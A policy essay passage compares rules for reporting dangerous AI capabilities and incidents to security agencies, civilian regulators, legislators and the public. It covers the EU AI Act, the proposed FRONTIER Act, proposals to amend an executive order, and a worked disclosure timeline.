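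The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed in 2025, gives developers 2 days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

Signatories also give the AI Office a report on each new model's risks and safeguards, normally by the time the model goes on the European market. The office can therefore learn about a dangerous capability before it harms anyone, but perhaps only on release day. By then, a security agency may have known about the capability for months. The office must protect trade secrets, and companies can remove sensitive details from their public summaries. The AI Act does not cover systems used only for military,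 defence or national security purposes.

The EU AI Act's duty to report serious incidents also depends on an uncertain definition. LawAI, a legal research group, notes in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a software distribution service. The company has not said whether it reported a breach of an Australian government health portal in June. LawAI thinks uncertainty about what counts as a serious incident may partly explain this, and favours a broader reading of the term.

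### Civilian oversight under the FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, would give the main role in federal oversight to a new civilian official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, led the group that introduced it. The House referred it to two committees on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

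Developers would have to report an incident to the under secretary within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had happened. A loss of control would count even if nobody was hurt, so the Hugging Face break-in would probably have qualified. The bill's definition of catastrophic risk also includes help developing cyber weapons, which would have made developers more likely than under SB 53 to mention the encryption findings in their quarterly risk summaries.

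The bill also has a rule for models that developers supply in secret. A developer must normally publish a safety report by the time it first lets others use a new model. If it supplies the model in confidence for security reasons, it can delay publication until it offers the model without requiring confidentiality. But it must give the report to the under secretary by the time the confidential use begins. The NSA could still use a model in secret, but a civilian official would know about it from the first day. The rule would not cover a briefing that gives no access to the model, or access mainly for testing, because neither counts as deployment.

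The under secretary might not be independent. The Commerce Secretary would appoint the official, and in 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic and negotiated the company's commitments. The bill would partly compensate by requiring the largest developers to hire licensed outside verifiers and give them unredacted material. By contrast, the companies that admitted private evaluators in late 2026 did so by choice and largely set the terms themselves.

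The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office describes a power that would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days. A final order would need written findings and would expire after 90 days unless the secretary made fresh findings. Developers could request a quick hearing and then go to court, and Congress would receive every order.

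The bill's process would be the only way for federal officials to restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. That would give a developer much more protection than Anthropic had in June 2026, when it received a directive without specific reasons. But officials might still avoid the bill's safeguards by citing a different ground, such as ordinary export policy.

Congress would learn more about emergency orders than about capabilities. From 2028 it would receive a yearly incident report that omits company names, but the bill does not require the under secretary to send it the quarterly risk summaries. The bill would also override state incident-reporting laws, including SB 53 and the RAISE Act. State attorneys general could request the federal reports, but the bill does not give state legislators that right.

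### Proposals for improving the executive order

The Federation of American Scientists, a science policy group, suggested smaller changes that would leave Executive Order 14409 in place. In the group's *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (October 2026), Mingyan Liu argues that the order lets the NSA's director both set the standard for covered frontier models and decide which models meet it. Nobody outside the process is assigned to catch mistakes.

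Liu proposes that the Defense Department appoint outside assessors from federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. These centres have secure facilities and technical staff, and don't depend on money from the developers they would assess. Government agencies would still make the final decision. Liu accepts that the extra step would take time and money, but considers this manageable because the centres already work under government contracts.

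The centres would be more independent of developers than of the government. They already work with the agencies responsible for the tests, and the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would choose them. They could well catch a technical error in the threshold, but they would be less likely to object if the NSA recommended a delay partly to protect its own hacking tools.

Liu also wants NIST to consult the NSA and CISA and then publish criteria for trusted partners, based on what an organisation does. A hospital group or water company could then see whether it might qualify for early access, and outsiders could question a surprising choice. This could bring more defenders into the scheme, but Congress and the public would not learn about a dangerous capability through either proposal alone.

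### An example timeline

Existing laws and proposals suggest parts of a layered rule that would fix when each group learns about a capability and how much detail it receives. The timeline below illustrates this with invented dates. On day 0, a developer discovers that its unreleased model can break a security product used by thousands of organisations.

In a private briefing, the developer tells one security agency, which decides who else should know. The layered rule requires the developer to tell both the security agency and a civilian agency within 72 hours, and the law sets the dates for later disclosures.

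| Who learns? | Private briefing | Layered rule | What a delay protects | What a delay costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security agency | Day 3 | Day 3 | The developer's chance to check the result | Time to protect government networks |
| Civilian agency | Day 60 | Day 3 | The secret, because fewer people know it | A second opinion and planning for civilian networks |
| Cleared legislators | Day 150 | Day 10 | The agencies' time to assess the claim | Oversight of the agencies' first decisions |
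| Affected defenders | Day 120 | Day 30 | The method, while experts prepare instructions | Time for repairs |
| Public | Day 180 | Day 90 | Systems that still need repairs | Customers' chance to protect themselves or change supplier |

On day 30, defenders would learn which product to replace or reconfigure, but not how the attack works. On day 90, the public would learn about the danger and what to do about it. The attack method could stay secret until most organisations had finished their repairs. If an agency needed to postpone the public notice, it would have to give the legislators its reasons in writing.

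Suppose repairs take 60 days and an attacker independently develops the same capability on day 150. Under the private briefing, defenders start on day 120 and finish on day 180, so they are exposed for 30 days. Under the layered rule, they finish on day 90, with 60 days to spare.

A leak could reverse this result. In the worst case, someone gives the attacker a working method on day 30, just as defenders begin their repairs, leaving them exposed for 60 days. If the chance of such a leak under the layered rule is *p*, the average exposure is 60*p* days. Even if the private briefing never leaks, this exceeds its 30 days of exposure only if *p* is more than one half. A less damaging leak would have to be even more likely to make the layered rule worse.

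The result depends on defenders being able to act on the warning. If the model had instead designed a dangerous pathogen with no treatment, an early warning to thousands of organisations would help them little and could alert an attacker. A rule for that kind of capability should at first limit warnings to a small group of defenders, perhaps vaccine researchers and companies that make DNA.

Telling cleared legislators early lets them question the security agency's decisions while officials can still change them, regardless of how fast anyone can make repairs. Under the private briefing, legislators learn 147 days after the agency. By then the agency could have used the capability abroad, asked developers to stop related research and decided to delay the warning to hospitals. The layered rule cuts the delay to a week.

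### Leaks, expertise and candour

Sending reports to more recipients raises the risk of a leak, and a coordinating office would be an especially attractive target because it would hold reports from several developers. Companies also worry about commercial secrets. ArcaMax quotes Patrick Hedger of NetChoice, a technology industry group, objecting that the audits and data-sharing duties in an earlier federal proposal could put trade secrets at risk.

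A rule can reduce these dangers by giving each recipient only the information it needs. O'Brien and colleagues would give the coordinator the minimum needed to sort reports. Kolt and colleagues would let developers report some dangerous capabilities to only some of the participating agencies, and remove companies' names from some of the reports that competitors see. These measures can't hide that a capability exists, and competitors may still guess which company filed a report.

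Civilian agencies may also lack the staff to understand what they receive. O'Brien and colleagues estimated that the coordinating office would need about 15 staff and $8 million a year to process 100 to 1,000 reports. That $8 million is most of CAISI's reported $10 million budget, and it would pay for little of the testing needed to check the reports. Vague definitions could add to the work, because developers that feared penalties might report every minor result.

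Money and standard forms would help with the workload, but a civilian office would still lack the NSA's classified knowledge, such as whether a foreign service is already using a weakness. That is a good reason to include the NSA in the assessment, but the NSA need not be the only recipient. The Vulnerabilities Equities Process already brings civilian departments into decisions about secret software flaws. The government could also give some civilian staff security clearances, or use the research centres Liu recommends.

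A legal duty to report could also make developers less candid. Kolt and colleagues warned that if companies must disclose the results of safety tests, some may test less thoroughly. Companies may also fear lawsuits or bad publicity if they admit a dangerous result. In a private conversation, an engineer might mention an early suspicion that a lawyer would remove from a formal report.

Some of these fears have practical remedies. Kolt and colleagues suggest protecting developers from liability for their reports and penalising those that misreport negligently or deliberately. The European Commission's guidance does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. A formal duty also need not replace private conversations. Engineers could still call an agency about a suspicion, and the duty to report would begin once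 they had enough evidence.

Protection from lawsuits won't help if a company avoids a test because it fears the result. SB 53 partly addresses this by requiring large developers to publish frameworks for assessing dangerous capabilities and to follow them. It also protects employees responsible for managing critical safety risks if they report a serious danger or a breach of the law. But each developer writes its own framework, so a company could leave out a test it wants to avoid, such as one for breaking encryption. A reporting rule would work better if a civilian agency set a minimum list of tests and could add to it as models improved.
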